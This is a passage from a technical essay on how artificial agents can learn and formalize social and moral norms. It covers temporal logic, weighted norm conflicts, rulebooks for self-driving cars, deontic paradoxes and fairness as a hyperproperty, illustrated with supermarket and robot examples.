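A separate list contains the conditions that make *normal* false, and it can start with alarms. If a blackout turns out to matter too, the learner adds it to the list without changing the rule. LTL has no defaults, so a program outside the formula must set *normal* to true at each step unless something on the list applies. Each norm needs its own list, because an alarm suspends the queuing norm but makes blocking the exit worse. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) uses defeasible laws in a logical version of Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. The paper's defaults concern what an action will cause.

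Defaults keep the rule short, but someone still has to list the exceptions. The learned exception for alarms is too broad, because it would let someone leave with unpaid goods during a fire drill. A learner could instead store a purpose beside each rule. If the purpose of paying is that the shop receives money for what customers take, a shopper in a real fire can run at once and either leave the basket behind or pay later. The purpose would also cover blackouts, without further observations. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, similarly want agents to combine norms with values, so that they can depart from a norm when following it would lead to a worse outcome.

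However, several purposes usually fit the same behavior. People might queue because it is fair or because it is quick, and whether a customer with a single question may skip the line depends on the purpose. Some exceptions also don't serve the rule's purpose. The child escaping the bee makes as much noise as any other, but people excuse her because something else matters more, so her case is a conflict between norms.

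An agent can also ask. The clerk with the torn shirt could call a manager, and the friend with the 10-dollar limit could answer a text message. Asking avoids both guessing at a purpose and waiting for a fifth alarm. It fails when there is no time, as with the truck, and the answer is one person's opinion.

The argument against learning from examples has weakened since 2023. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues improved decisions in new scenarios with only 50 explained answers, although they covered only six kinds of situation and took the majority's view as the standard. The argument against complete lists still holds. Each reply leaves one judgment outside the rule, either whether the situation is normal, whether the purpose still applies, or whether there is something to ask about. To make any of these judgments, the agent must notice the relevant fact, just as the Bayesian learner needed a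 word for the alarm. A delivery robot that represents the traffic light and its distance from people, but not whether someone else has another way off the road, has no reason to ask anyone whether it should move.

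## What to do when norms conflict, and how to learn which one wins

A man faints in a supermarket doorway and a customer kneels beside him. She obeys the norm of helping people in need but breaks the norm against blocking the exit, and she cannot obey both. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) defines a norm conflict as a situation in which the probability of obeying all one's norms is zero.

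An agent that plans with LTL formulas looks for the behavior most likely to satisfy all its norms. In the doorway, every behavior has zero probability of doing so, which gives the agent no basis for choosing between kneeling, walking past and lying down.

Deontic logic has a related problem. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, describe "normative explosion": basic principles of the logic imply that someone with two incompatible duties has a duty to do everything. The standard logic counts an act as obligatory if it is done in every ideal world. When duties conflict, no world is ideal, so this is trivially true of any act, and the customer would also be obliged to set fire to the shop.

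### Suspending a norm at a price

Kasenberg and Scheutz's solution lets the agent suspend a norm for a while and charges it for each step of the suspension. It uses the violation cost from their earlier search for formulas, and gives each norm a weight w for its importance. The total cost of a trajectory τ is

w₁ · Viol₁(τ) + w₂ · Viol₂(τ) + … + wₙ · Violₙ(τ)

The agent chooses between keeping and suspending as in the search for formulas, but it does so for each norm separately, and each suspended step adds that norm's weight to the penalty instead of 1. The agent plans to keep the total penalty as low as possible on average. Suppose the doorway norm has weight 1 and the helping norm weight 10. Ignoring discounting, kneeling in the doorway for three steps adds 3 to the penalty, while leaving the man unattended for three steps adds 30. Since every step in the doorway adds to the penalty, the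 agent also has a reason to move as soon as the man is back on his feet.

### A cleaning robot in four situations

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person. The person wanders between the rooms and makes messes, and the robot has to return to its dock to recharge. It has up to four norms:

- Keep all rooms clean (weight 1).
- Do not talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5).
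- Do not get damaged (weight 200).
- Do not injure people or let them be injured (weight 40,000).

The discount factor is 0.99.

| Situation | Cost of the options | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messes, with only the cleaning norm in force | Short suspensions to recharge cost less than a dead battery and a permanently dirty room | Cleans as long as it can, then docks |
| A puddle that would damage the robot and dries up in three steps | Waiting 2.97, vacuuming 200 | Waits, and meanwhile cleans any mess in the other room |
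| Broken glass that would damage the robot and injure the person | Leaving it for one step at least 5,001, vacuuming 200 | Vacuums up the glass |
| Broken glass, while the person is on the phone in the other room | Warning the person and leaving the glass 103.96, vacuuming 200 | Interrupts the call and leaves the glass |

The 5,001 is the sum of 5,000 (40,000 × 0.125) for the one-in-eight chance that the person walks into the room with the glass and 1 for the dirty floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider the robot's behavior reasonable in all four situations.

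The last result depends on the discount factor. The interruption accounts for 3.96 of the 103.96, because there is an 80% chance that the person is still talking when the robot arrives. The other 100, or 1/(1 − 0.99), is the discounted cost of leaving glass on the floor forever. With a discount factor of 0.996, that cost would be 250, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less. They mention using the average cost per step instead, but then a temporary violation would not matter at all.

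### Recovering the weights from behavior

In these tests the designers chose the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, try to infer them from a demonstrator who faces conflicts. The learner starts with a list of candidate norms, a model of the world and some recordings. It looks for weights under which an agent that minimizes violation cost would behave as the demonstrator did. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, since multiplying them all by the same number changes nothing. The method has four parts:

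1. It builds an observed policy from the recordings, as the action-based objective does in the search for formulas. In each product state, this policy gives equal probability to the actions the demonstrator took there.
2. It calculates how an agent with the current weights would behave. This agent follows a Boltzmann policy, which makes an action exponentially less likely the more it costs. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(−β · Viol(s, a)), where Viol(s, a) is the expected weighted cost of taking a and acting as well as possible afterwards. A large β makes the agent nearly always pick the cheapest action.
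3. It measures the gap between the two policies by relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one state this is the sum over actions of π°(a) · ln(π°(a)/π_B(a)), where π° is the observed policy and π_B the Boltzmann policy. The learner adds up the gaps over the states that the observed policy is expected to pass through, with discounting.
4. It changes the weights a little in the direction that narrows the gap. If the result breaks the constraints on the weights, it moves to the nearest set of weights that satisfies them. This is projected gradient descent.

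The Boltzmann policy is useful because it changes smoothly with the weights, while an optimal policy jumps from one action to another. It also gives every action some probability, so relative entropy is defined.

Suppose the learner has a recording of the customer kneeling in the doorway. Kneeling breaks the doorway norm by 3 units, and walking past would have broken the helping norm by 10. Let β be 1, and let the learner start with a weight of 0.8 for the doorway norm and 0.2 for the helping norm. The weighted violation is then 2.4 for kneeling and 2.0 for walking past, so the model gives kneeling a probability of only 40%, and the gap is −ln 0.401 ≈ 0.91. On average the model's agent breaks the helping norm by 6 units and the doorway norm by 1.2, while the customer broke them by 0 and 3. The learner therefore raises the weight for helping and lowers the weight for the doorway. With weights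 of 0.5 each, the probability of kneeling rises to 97% and the gap falls to 0.03.

The observed policy is easily distorted when the demonstrators are human. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, so any action she took even once counts as permissible. If 99 customers knelt and one walked past in the same state, the observed policy would give each action a probability of one half.

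### What a small grid reveals

The test world is a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has two norms, which are to always be in the top-left "good" cell (weight w₁) and never be in the "bad" cell between the start and the good cell (weight w₂). A move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions. The demonstrator was again the researchers' own planner.

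The demonstrator's behavior depends on the ratio w₂/w₁. For each kind of behavior, Kasenberg and Scheutz chose one pair of weights, recorded ten runs of ten steps, and had the learner recover the weights. They also gave the learner two false candidate norms, "never be in the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell."

| w₂/w₁ | Behavior | True weights (w₁, w₂) | Recovered weights (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
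| Below 1.82 | Goes straight up through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Goes around through the center | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 |
| 9.5 to 14 | Goes around by the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 |
| Above 14 | Stays away from the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 |

The value of 1.82 is close to the 2 given by counting steps. Without slips or discounting, the straight route spends two steps outside the good cell, one of them in the bad cell, for a penalty of 2w₁ + w₂. The route through the center spends four steps outside the good cell, for a penalty of 4w₁. The penalties are equal when w₂ = 2w₁.

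Slips account for the other values. If all three wrong directions are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/15. An agent that stays in the good cell by pushing against the wall therefore slips into the bad cell about once in 15 steps. Each step there saves w₁ but costs w₂/15 on average, so being there stops paying when w₂ exceeds 15w₁. The center cell also borders the bad one and carries the same risk. The route along the right-hand side avoids that risk but takes two more steps, each of which forgoes a net saving of w₁ − w₂/15. The two routes are equal when

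w₂/15 = 2(w₁ − w₂/15), or w₂ = 10w₁

With the same corrections, the agent switches away from the straight route at about 1.9 instead of 2. The estimates of 1.9, 10 and 15 are all slightly above the reported values, probably because they leave out discounting and the time an agent needs to recover from a slip.

The recovered weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly in the first three cases, and the false candidates got weights of at most 0.019. The weights could still be far off. In the first case the true ratio was 1 and the learned ratio was about 0.5. Every ratio below 1.82 produces the same behavior in this grid, so the recordings only show that the ratio is below 1.82.

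The difference would matter if three bad cells lay in a row between the start and the good cell, and going around them took two extra steps. The demonstrator, who weighs the norms equally, would go around, because three bad steps are worse than two extra ones. The learner would count the three bad steps as 1.5 and walk straight through. Kasenberg and Scheutz hope that learned weights will help an agent in new conflicts, but the weights will help only if the old conflicts have narrowed the interval enough.

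Recordings in which norms never conflict do not show which norm takes priority. A learner that watches a thousand customers pay and leave without stopping still cannot tell whether paying matters more than keeping the doorway clear. The informative cases are the rare ones in which norms conflict, such as when a man faints in the doorway.

In the fourth case the recovered policy was wrong in some cells, and the learner gave a weight of 0.066 to the false norm against being in the good cell. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that they set β too low. The false norm is also a plausible inference from the recordings. The demonstrator avoided the good cell because it was next to the bad one, and an agent that considered the good cell itself forbidden would have behaved much the same.

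The method is impractical for more than a few norms. An agent with four norms must consider 16 combinations of kept and suspended norms at each step, and one with 20 norms must consider more than a million. The number of product states also grows exponentially, because each norm adds its own automaton. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest finding ways to pick out the few norms relevant at a given moment. The learner must also be given the candidate norms in advance. Kasenberg planned to combine this learner with the search for formulas, so that an agent could learn several norms and their weights together.

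### Weights or a ranking

An agent could rank norms instead of weighing them, and never break a higher one for the sake of a lower one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks it, for example by the time spent above the speed limit. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order, which may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher rule that y breaks more than x does.

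This definition also works when every option breaks some rule, so nothing like the zero-probability problem arises. Censi and colleagues illustrate it with a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (shortest) | yes | no | yes |
| b | no | no | yes |
| c | no | yes | no |
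| d (longest) | no | yes | no |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and the rule for short paths ranks lowest. If the two rules in between, lane keeping and clearance, are not ranked against each other, paths b and d are both better than a, and c is better than d, but neither b nor c is better than the other. The car's maker may choose either. Ranking lane keeping above clearance makes b the best path, and the opposite ranking makes c the best.

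Ranking norms instead of weighting them prevents many small breaches from outweighing a grave one. Suppose a supermarket robot has a norm against knocking people over, with weight 1,000, and one against keeping customers waiting, with weight 1 per customer per time step. It has to bring change to the tills, where 50 customers are waiting, but a clerk on a ladder will block the only aisle for 30 steps. Ignoring discounting, waiting for the clerk carries a total penalty of 1,500, so the robot pushes past and knocks the clerk off the ladder. A weight of 10,000 would prevent this with 50 customers but not with 500. If the norm against knocking people over ranks first, the robot waits however long the queue is.

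But a strict ranking can give absurd results when risks are small. Merging onto a highway always carries some risk of a collision, so a car that ranks avoiding collisions above making progress will never merge if staying on the ramp is even slightly safer. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses rulebooks in which every rule has a threshold of acceptable risk. Any risk below the threshold counts as zero, and the car then chooses by the lower-ranked rules. If no option is below the threshold, the car minimizes the risk before it considers anything else.

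Somebody still has to set the threshold and decide what it applies to. Suppose the threshold allows each merge a one-in-a-million risk of collision. A fleet that makes ten million merges a year at just under that risk would meet the threshold every time but could expect nearly ten collisions a year, all of which a weighted sum would count.

A ranking can also put the wrong norm first. In one of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car is travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in its lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car cannot avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to brake and so hits at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault ranks higher, it stays in its lane and has the harder crash. Censi and colleagues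 present this as a useful way to express liability, but a passenger might prefer the softer crash.

Weights can act as a ranking if they are far enough apart. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, scores a breach of a rule at 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. For four rules in strict order the scores are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule is worse than breaking all the others together. This reproduces the ranking as long as each rule is either kept or broken, with no partial breaches. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) also represents a ranking by a weighted sum, but adjusts the weights while the program searches for a solution. In a driving test it did better than a method that handled the rules one at a time from the top, which got stuck on poor solutions.

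The cleaning robot's weights also come close to a ranking. Because of discounting, the total penalty for a dirty room can never exceed 100, which is less than the 200 for a single step of damage now. The total penalty for damage can never exceed 20,000, half the penalty for one injury. The order breaks down when the injury is uncertain. A one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring the person carries an expected penalty of 40, so the robot would accept that risk to save itself from damage.

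Censi and colleagues also let rules of equal rank in a rulebook be merged into a weighted sum. Kasenberg and Scheutz likewise propose ranking norms first and using weights only among norms of equal rank, although their robot uses weights for all norms. Combining ranks and weights this way seems most sensible for the supermarket, with people's safety ranked highest and the norms about the queue, the magazines and the doorway weighed against each other at a lower rank.

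### Letting the later instruction win

Some conflicts between instructions are better explained by a change of mind than by a difference in importance. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, give the example of a sister who said weeks ago "Do not help me cook" and now says "Help me cook these vegetables." In their logic, the conclusions drawn from each statement hold until a later statement contradicts them.

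A ban extends to more specific acts, so if the sister forbids cooking vegetables, she also forbids cooking peppers. A duty extends to more general acts, so a duty to help cook vegetables implies a duty to help. If she first forbids cooking vegetables and then asks for help cooking them, the request creates an exception to the ban, but cooking peppers without her remains forbidden. If the ban comes second, it cancels the request.

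*Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2018) surveys the field and identifies three classic principles, which give priority to the most recent norm, the most specific one, or the one from the highest authority. Olson and colleagues argue that the preference for specific norms is unnecessary, because the cases that seem to need it contain no conflict. For example, "You must cook on Monday" and "You cannot cook vegetables in the morning" are compatible, since you can obey both by cooking something else.

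This reasoning works poorly in the doorway case. "You must help people who collapse" and "You must not stand in the doorway" are compatible in the same way, so the logic would imply that the customer should help the man without standing in the doorway. She cannot, because he fell there. If we add that helping him means standing in the doorway, the later statement wins, so her duty depends on which rule the manager happened to mention last. A logic of this kind is suited to tracking what one person wants. It does not represent how much each norm matters, and it learns from statements, so it cannot learn from a recording of people's behavior.

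Santos and colleagues conclude that no single method is best for all systems. They also found hardly any work on the moral side of norm conflicts.

### Learning a ranking

If people follow a strict ranking, a learner needs little evidence. Four rules have only 24 possible orders, and one clear conflict between two rules shows which ranks higher. But one conflict also fits many sets of weights. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that crossed into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and read this as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Under a strict ranking, the same car would drive on the wrong side for miles to avoid a single bump. Under weights, it broke one rule briefly to avoid a large breach of another. To tell a ranking from weights, a learner has to see conflicts between the same two rules with breaches of different sizes.

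Recent methods mostly use people's comparisons of outcomes, so they can include conflicts that seldom occur. In *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rahmani and Fu (2025) learn from judgments that one sequence of events is better than another. Their algorithm infers both the person's temporal goals and the order among them, and represents both in a finite automaton with a preference order over the possible results of a sequence. The order may be partial, so someone can prefer paying to stealing and have no view on which of two queues is better. Chang and colleagues also check their driving rules and priorities against human choices between trajectories.

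*Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) extends earlier work that learns weights for the parts of a signal temporal logic formula from pairwise comparisons. The new method also accepts rankings and demonstrations, and it searches only among safe behaviors, even when the user's preferences conflict with safety. Censi and colleagues similarly recommend fixing safety rules at the top of a car's rulebook and using data from local drivers to learn parameters such as the distance to keep from obstacles, so that bad data cannot make the car less safe.

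They estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups, while their own cars used about 15 rules. They think only human safety's place as the top priority is beyond discussion, and that regulators should set the priorities concerning safety and liability after a public debate. A system that learned these priorities from observed traffic would copy those of drivers, who put speed first on many roads.

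Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a learner could ask people about invented dilemmas. In a good dilemma, the preferred choice would switch at a weight ratio in the middle of the range that the evidence still allows. After the first recording in the grid, the ratio of the two weights could be anything below 1.82. Asking whether the agent should cross three bad cells to save two steps would show whether the ratio is above or below two thirds. Roy and Huang's learner uses the same approach to choose between formulas, and it also depends on a teacher who answers consistently.

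## Moral rules that a logic of single traces cannot state

Weights and rankings settle conflicts between norms that an agent can already express in LTL. An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, and some moral rules do not fit that form. Adding a few propositions solves the problem in some cases. In others, the rule compares several traces or depends on something that no trace records.

### Permissions that nobody uses

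Two supermarkets have the same layout and magazine rack. One lets customers read the magazines and the other forbids it, but nobody reads them in either shop. The recordings from the two shops could be identical. The formula G ¬*read* expresses the ban, but it is also true of every visit to the shop that has no ban.

The formula F *read*, "she reads a magazine at some point", does not express the permission, because it is a prediction and is false of every customer who ignores the rack. This is so even though F relates to G as "permitted" relates to "obligatory". F *read* means the same as ¬G ¬*read*, and deontic logic defines "permitted" as "not obligatory not to".

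Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that every such translation fails. Suppose some LTL formula Ob(p) meant "p is obligatory" and was true of exactly the traces that comply with this duty. Its negation, ¬Ob(p), would then mean "p is not obligatory". This is a permission, which nobody can violate, so every trace complies with it and ¬Ob(p) would have to be true of every trace. A trace that complies with the duty would then make both Ob(p) and ¬Ob(p) true, which is impossible.

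The proof applies only to translations in which "not" keeps its deontic meaning. It doesn't apply to Kasenberg and Scheutz's formulas, because G ¬*block* only describes the traces that comply, and its negation describes the traces that don't.

Branching-time logics describe many possible futures instead of one sequence. According to *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013), they can therefore express that a certain course of events exists. In computation tree logic (CTL), EF *read* means that the shopper reads a magazine in some possible future. This expresses ability rather than permission, since she can also steal. To express permission, the formula has to be evaluated on a model that contains only the acceptable futures. EF *read* is then true of the shop that allows reading and false of the one that does not.

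A learner of CTL formulas also needs such models as examples. The program in *Inferring Properties in Computation Tree Logic* (2023) takes sets of good and bad Kripke structures, which are diagrams of states and the possible steps between them, and looks for the smallest formula that is true of all the good ones and none of the bad ones. A camera records only one path through such a diagram at a time, and a path that nobody takes never appears. More recordings of the same customers will not help, so the learner again needs signs, answers or reactions.

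### Duties that arise after a breach

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbors.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

All four statements can be true together, but in standard deontic logic statements 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbors, while 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to (*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, 2025). Rewriting statement 2 or 3 removes the contradiction, but the rewritten statement then follows from one of the others. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes the standard versions as either inconsistent or redundant.

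LTL has no "ought", so it avoids the contradiction but runs into the redundancy. Let *unpaid* mean that a shopper is outside with goods she has not paid for. One shop rule, G ¬*unpaid*, forbids leaving without paying. A second, G(*unpaid* → F *pay*), requires anyone who has left without paying to pay later. Whenever the first rule is true, the second is true too, because *unpaid* never holds. Their conjunction is therefore equivalent to G ¬*unpaid* alone, and it is false both for a shopper who comes back to pay and for one who never does.

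Neufeld and colleagues prove that, for any pair of rules of this kind, if an agent must comply fully, deleting the duty that follows a breach changes nothing. Under weak compliance, which excuses a breach if the agent fulfills the duty that follows it, deleting the original duty changes nothing in most cases. The shop's rules then reduce to G(*unpaid* → F *pay*), which lets anyone leave without paying as long as they pay some day. That may be tolerable for debts. But in a well-known puzzle the rules are "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently", and weak compliance would let an agent kill anyone as long as it did so gently.

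They illustrate both failures with a simulated merchant who carries wood and ore through a forest to a market. The merchant should stay out of areas with bandits, but if it enters one, it should negotiate by handing over its goods. Under full compliance it can never leave home, because every way out leads through bandits. Under weak compliance its most profitable route goes through both dangerous areas, including one it could have avoided. Neufeld and colleagues chose these routes by hand from those that satisfied the formulas. The merchant behaved as intended under a normative supervisor, a program that reasons in deontic logic at every step and removes unacceptable actions. But the supervisor doesn't plan ahead to avoid bad situations.

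The collapse comes from joining the two rules into one formula with one verdict. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method for norm conflicts keeps norms separate and adds up their weighted violations. If the rule against killing has weight w₁ and the rule about gentleness has weight w₂, then, ignoring discounting, the total is 0 for sparing the victim, w₁ for killing gently and w₁ + w₂ for killing cruelly. Minimizing the same sum would lead the merchant to avoid bandits where it can and negotiate where it can't.

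Deontic logicians reached a similar solution. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* describes dyadic logics, in which an obligation always has a condition, as in O(t | g), "t is obligatory given g". The philosopher Lennart Åqvist's systems rank possible worlds from better to worse, and this ranking determines what is obligatory. Given that someone kills, she ought to do what happens in the best of the worlds where she kills. Duties after a breach thus need an ordering of traces, which weighted LTL formulas can provide.

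Another solution ties each duty to a time, so that Jones's duty to help has lapsed by the time his duty not to announce himself begins. This doesn't work for the gentle murder, because the killing and its gentleness happen at the same moment.

A learner can't infer a duty of this kind from people who never breach the original duty. Customers who pay at the till provide no evidence of what someone should do after stealing. Thieves provide poor evidence too, since someone who broke one rule may well break the next. The best evidence comes from accidental breaches, such as when a parent finds an unpaid apple in her child's hand outside the shop and goes back to pay.

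Utility-based obligations can use this evidence. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent ought to do what follows from its choices with the highest expected utility, which is defined in bad states as well as good ones. One agent on a grid ought to reach a checkpoint at the next step with a probability of at least 0.7. If it slips north towards a playground, it ought to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6 to try again. The researchers forced the agent north and confirmed that this second obligation held. IRL could recover such a utility from demonstrators who sometimes slip, although the obligations would again be relative to the demonstrator's own values.

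### A privacy law in LTL

The legal logician Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, combines permissions with duties after a breach to argue that LTL may be unsuitable for real norms. His example is an invented but realistic privacy act with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the illegal collection.
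3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of the personal information, but the company was never permitted to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. About a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, agreed without hesitation.

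Governatori translates the act by using G for prohibitions and F for permissions, the pairing that failed for the magazines. He adds an operator ⊗, where p ⊗ q means that p always holds or that a breach of p is followed by q:

- ¬*order* → (¬*personal* ⊗ *destroy*)
- *order* → F *personal*
- G ¬*personal* → G ¬*medical*
- F *personal* → F *medical*

The company's conduct satisfies all four formulas. The company has no court order and destroyed the personal information, so the formula with ⊗ is true. The formula about having an order is true because its condition is false. The ban on collecting medical information is true for the same reason, since it applies only to those who never collect personal information. The last formula is true because the company collected both kinds of information. The translation therefore wrongly classifies the company as complying with the act.

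Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in this translation and not in LTL, since "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". They describe the illegal runs directly:

F(¬*order* ∧ (*medical* ∨ (*personal* ∧ ¬F *destroy*)))

A run is illegal if, at some point without a court order, the company collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. The company's conduct satisfies this formula, as it should. Two more formulas divide the legal runs into those with no breach and those in which the company makes up for every breach. None of the three formulas has an operator for obligation or permission.

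Governatori had anticipated this reply. He accepts that his example defeats only one way of using LTL, but he considers descriptions of the legal runs useless. To write them, a person must first do the legal reasoning that the logic was supposed to do, working out which norms apply when and which runs violate them.

Neufeld and colleagues show that a program can do much of this work. For every possible combination of true propositions, their program uses a theorem prover for a deontic logic to determine which duties apply and whether the facts breach one. It then writes an LTL formula that bans the combinations in breach. They tested it on a rule with the same structure as the one in section 3, in which the merchant may cut wood from a tree only if it may pick wood up, and may pick it up only if it carries none. The resulting formula produced the right behavior in their game. However, the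 formula describes actions by their results, so a merchant already carrying wood could not walk from a tree to a neighboring square where wood was lying, because the formula cannot distinguish this from cutting the tree. Each added proposition also doubles the number of combinations the program has to check.

Governatori's objection is weaker against a learner. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) describes the standard task of learning LTL formulas from desired and undesired traces. Past court verdicts would supply both kinds of trace, and the learned formula could then classify new cases.

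The formula omits the connection between the sections. If parliament amended section 1 to allow personal information to be collected with the person's consent, anyone who read section 3 would know that consent now allows medical information to be collected too. A learner that has only the formula above would need new verdicts on medical information to learn this.

### Propositions for violations and duties

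The learner could keep the connection if its vocabulary included a proposition for "may collect personal information". Logicians have long added propositions of this kind. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes an early version for dynamic logic, a logic of actions, which added a single proposition meaning that a violation has occurred. An action was forbidden if it led to a state where this proposition was true. This version could not distinguish killing gently from killing cruelly, because both lead to a violation.

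A later version gave each norm its own numbered violation, and this change alone was enough to deal with some of the paradoxes and with duties after a breach. If V₁ means "has killed" and V₂ means "has killed cruelly", a gentle killing makes only V₁ true. Versions in temporal logic also had gaps. One covered obligations with deadlines but not repeated obligations, such as paying rent.

*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives each fact propositions that record whether it is obligatory or forbidden. The logic distinguishes explicit permission from the absence of a known ban. It can also represent a permission that can be used only once, such as the right to return a product before a deadline.

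Their main example is a version of Chisholm's puzzle with three rules for a pandemic:

- Anyone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until she tests negative.
- Anyone who tests positive while in quarantine must report the quarantine before she tests negative.
- While she is breaking quarantine, she must not report that she is in it.

A person is in quarantine when she tests positive, puts off reporting, and is out of the house when a negative result arrives. She both has to report and must not report, which standard deontic logic would treat as a contradiction. In Soldà and colleagues' logic, both duties can hold as long as it is settled whether she reported, because she has then broken one of them.

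To make a duty last, Soldà and colleagues use a "repeater", a proposition that carries it from one step to the next until the deadline or something, such as the end of a lockdown, cancels it. The repeater plays the same role as the "waiting" proposition in van Riemsdijk and colleagues' rescue robot. Breaking quarantine can also trigger a new duty, to pay a fine by the end of the month. They show how to translate a fragment of their logic that covers all these examples into LTL without an explosion in size.

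A larger vocabulary thus lets the logic express permissions and the duties that follow a breach. Learning these rules is still difficult, because a camera records that a woman leaves her house but not that she ought to have stayed in. Soldà and colleagues write their rules by hand. A learner would have to treat the duties as hidden facts and infer them from reactions, much as Cranefield and colleagues infer norms from reproaches.

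### Treating like cases alike

An alarm at the supermarket exit sometimes sounds by mistake. When it does, a clerk may search the customer's bag or wave her through. Either policy is acceptable, provided the clerk treats all customers the same. Consider two visits:

- t₁: {*beep*}, {*search*}, {*out*}
- t₂: {*beep*}, {*out*}

No formula about single traces can express this rule. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016) defines a trace property as a set of traces, which one can think of as the acceptable ones. A group of visits satisfies the property if every visit in the group belongs to the set. A shop whose only visit was t₁ has treated all its customers alike, so a trace property that expressed equal treatment would have to contain t₁, and it would have to contain t₂ for the same reason. The two visits together would then satisfy the property, even though a clerk who searched one of these customers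 and not the other did not treat them alike.

The argument holds for any set of traces, so a stronger logic of single traces cannot state these rules either. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) makes this point about QPTL, an extension of LTL that can express every regular trace property but cannot compare executions. Branching-time logics like CTL also follow only one path at a time.

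A rule about how traces relate to one another is called a hyperproperty. HyperLTL, which *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) defines, can express many of them by adding "for all traces" (∀) and "for some trace" (∃) to LTL. With π and π′ standing for any two visits, the clerk's rule is

∀π ∀π′ ((F *beep*_π ↔ F *beep*_π′) → (F *search*_π ↔ F *search*_π′))

This formula requires that if the alarm sounds in both visits or in neither, the clerk searches both customers or neither. Visits t₁ and t₂ each satisfy it on their own, but the pair violates it.

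Rewards have the same problem. Suppose a clerk earns points for each visit, and the number may depend on whether she searches the customer's bag. If she searches half the customers at random, her average falls between those of a clerk who searches everyone and a clerk who searches nobody. It can't be lower than both, although she is the only one of the three who breaks the rule.

The limit disappears if the trace covers more than one visit. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021) recalls an early insight that one can check a rule about several traces by modifying the system and checking single traces of the result. *CertiFair* (2022) uses this to verify that neural networks treat similar individuals similarly. No single input can show that a network is unfair, so its method builds a combined network that processes two inputs side by side. For the clerk, one trace could cover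 her whole day:

G(*beep* → X *search*) ∨ G(*beep* → X ¬*search*)

This is an ordinary LTL formula. Each kind of case needs its own copy of the formula, and ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 kinds. It also covers only customers who came in, so if nobody in work clothes set off the alarm that day, it does not show how the clerk would have treated such a person. If the clerk is a robot, one can check the HyperLTL formula against every run that the robot's program could produce, including runs with customers it has never met.

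*Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) presents what it calls the first learning algorithm for hyperproperties. The algorithm covers rules whose violations can always be shown with some fixed number k of traces, and the clerk's rule needs two. It is meant for verifying and building systems and detecting malicious behavior, not for learning norms.

Behavior can provide good evidence that people treat like cases alike. If a clerk flipped a coin to decide whether to search each customer, the chance that she would treat 20 customers who set off the alarm the same way would be about 1 in 500,000. It is harder to learn which cases count as alike. A clerk who searches only customers with backpacks is consistent if backpacks are what matters, but not if the alarm is. A learner with enough features can find some difference between any two customers, so it could explain every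 unequal treatment by a difference that nobody considers relevant, and the rule to treat like cases alike would forbid nothing. To learn which differences count, the learner needs to see which unequal treatments people complain about.

### Harm as a means, side effect or accident

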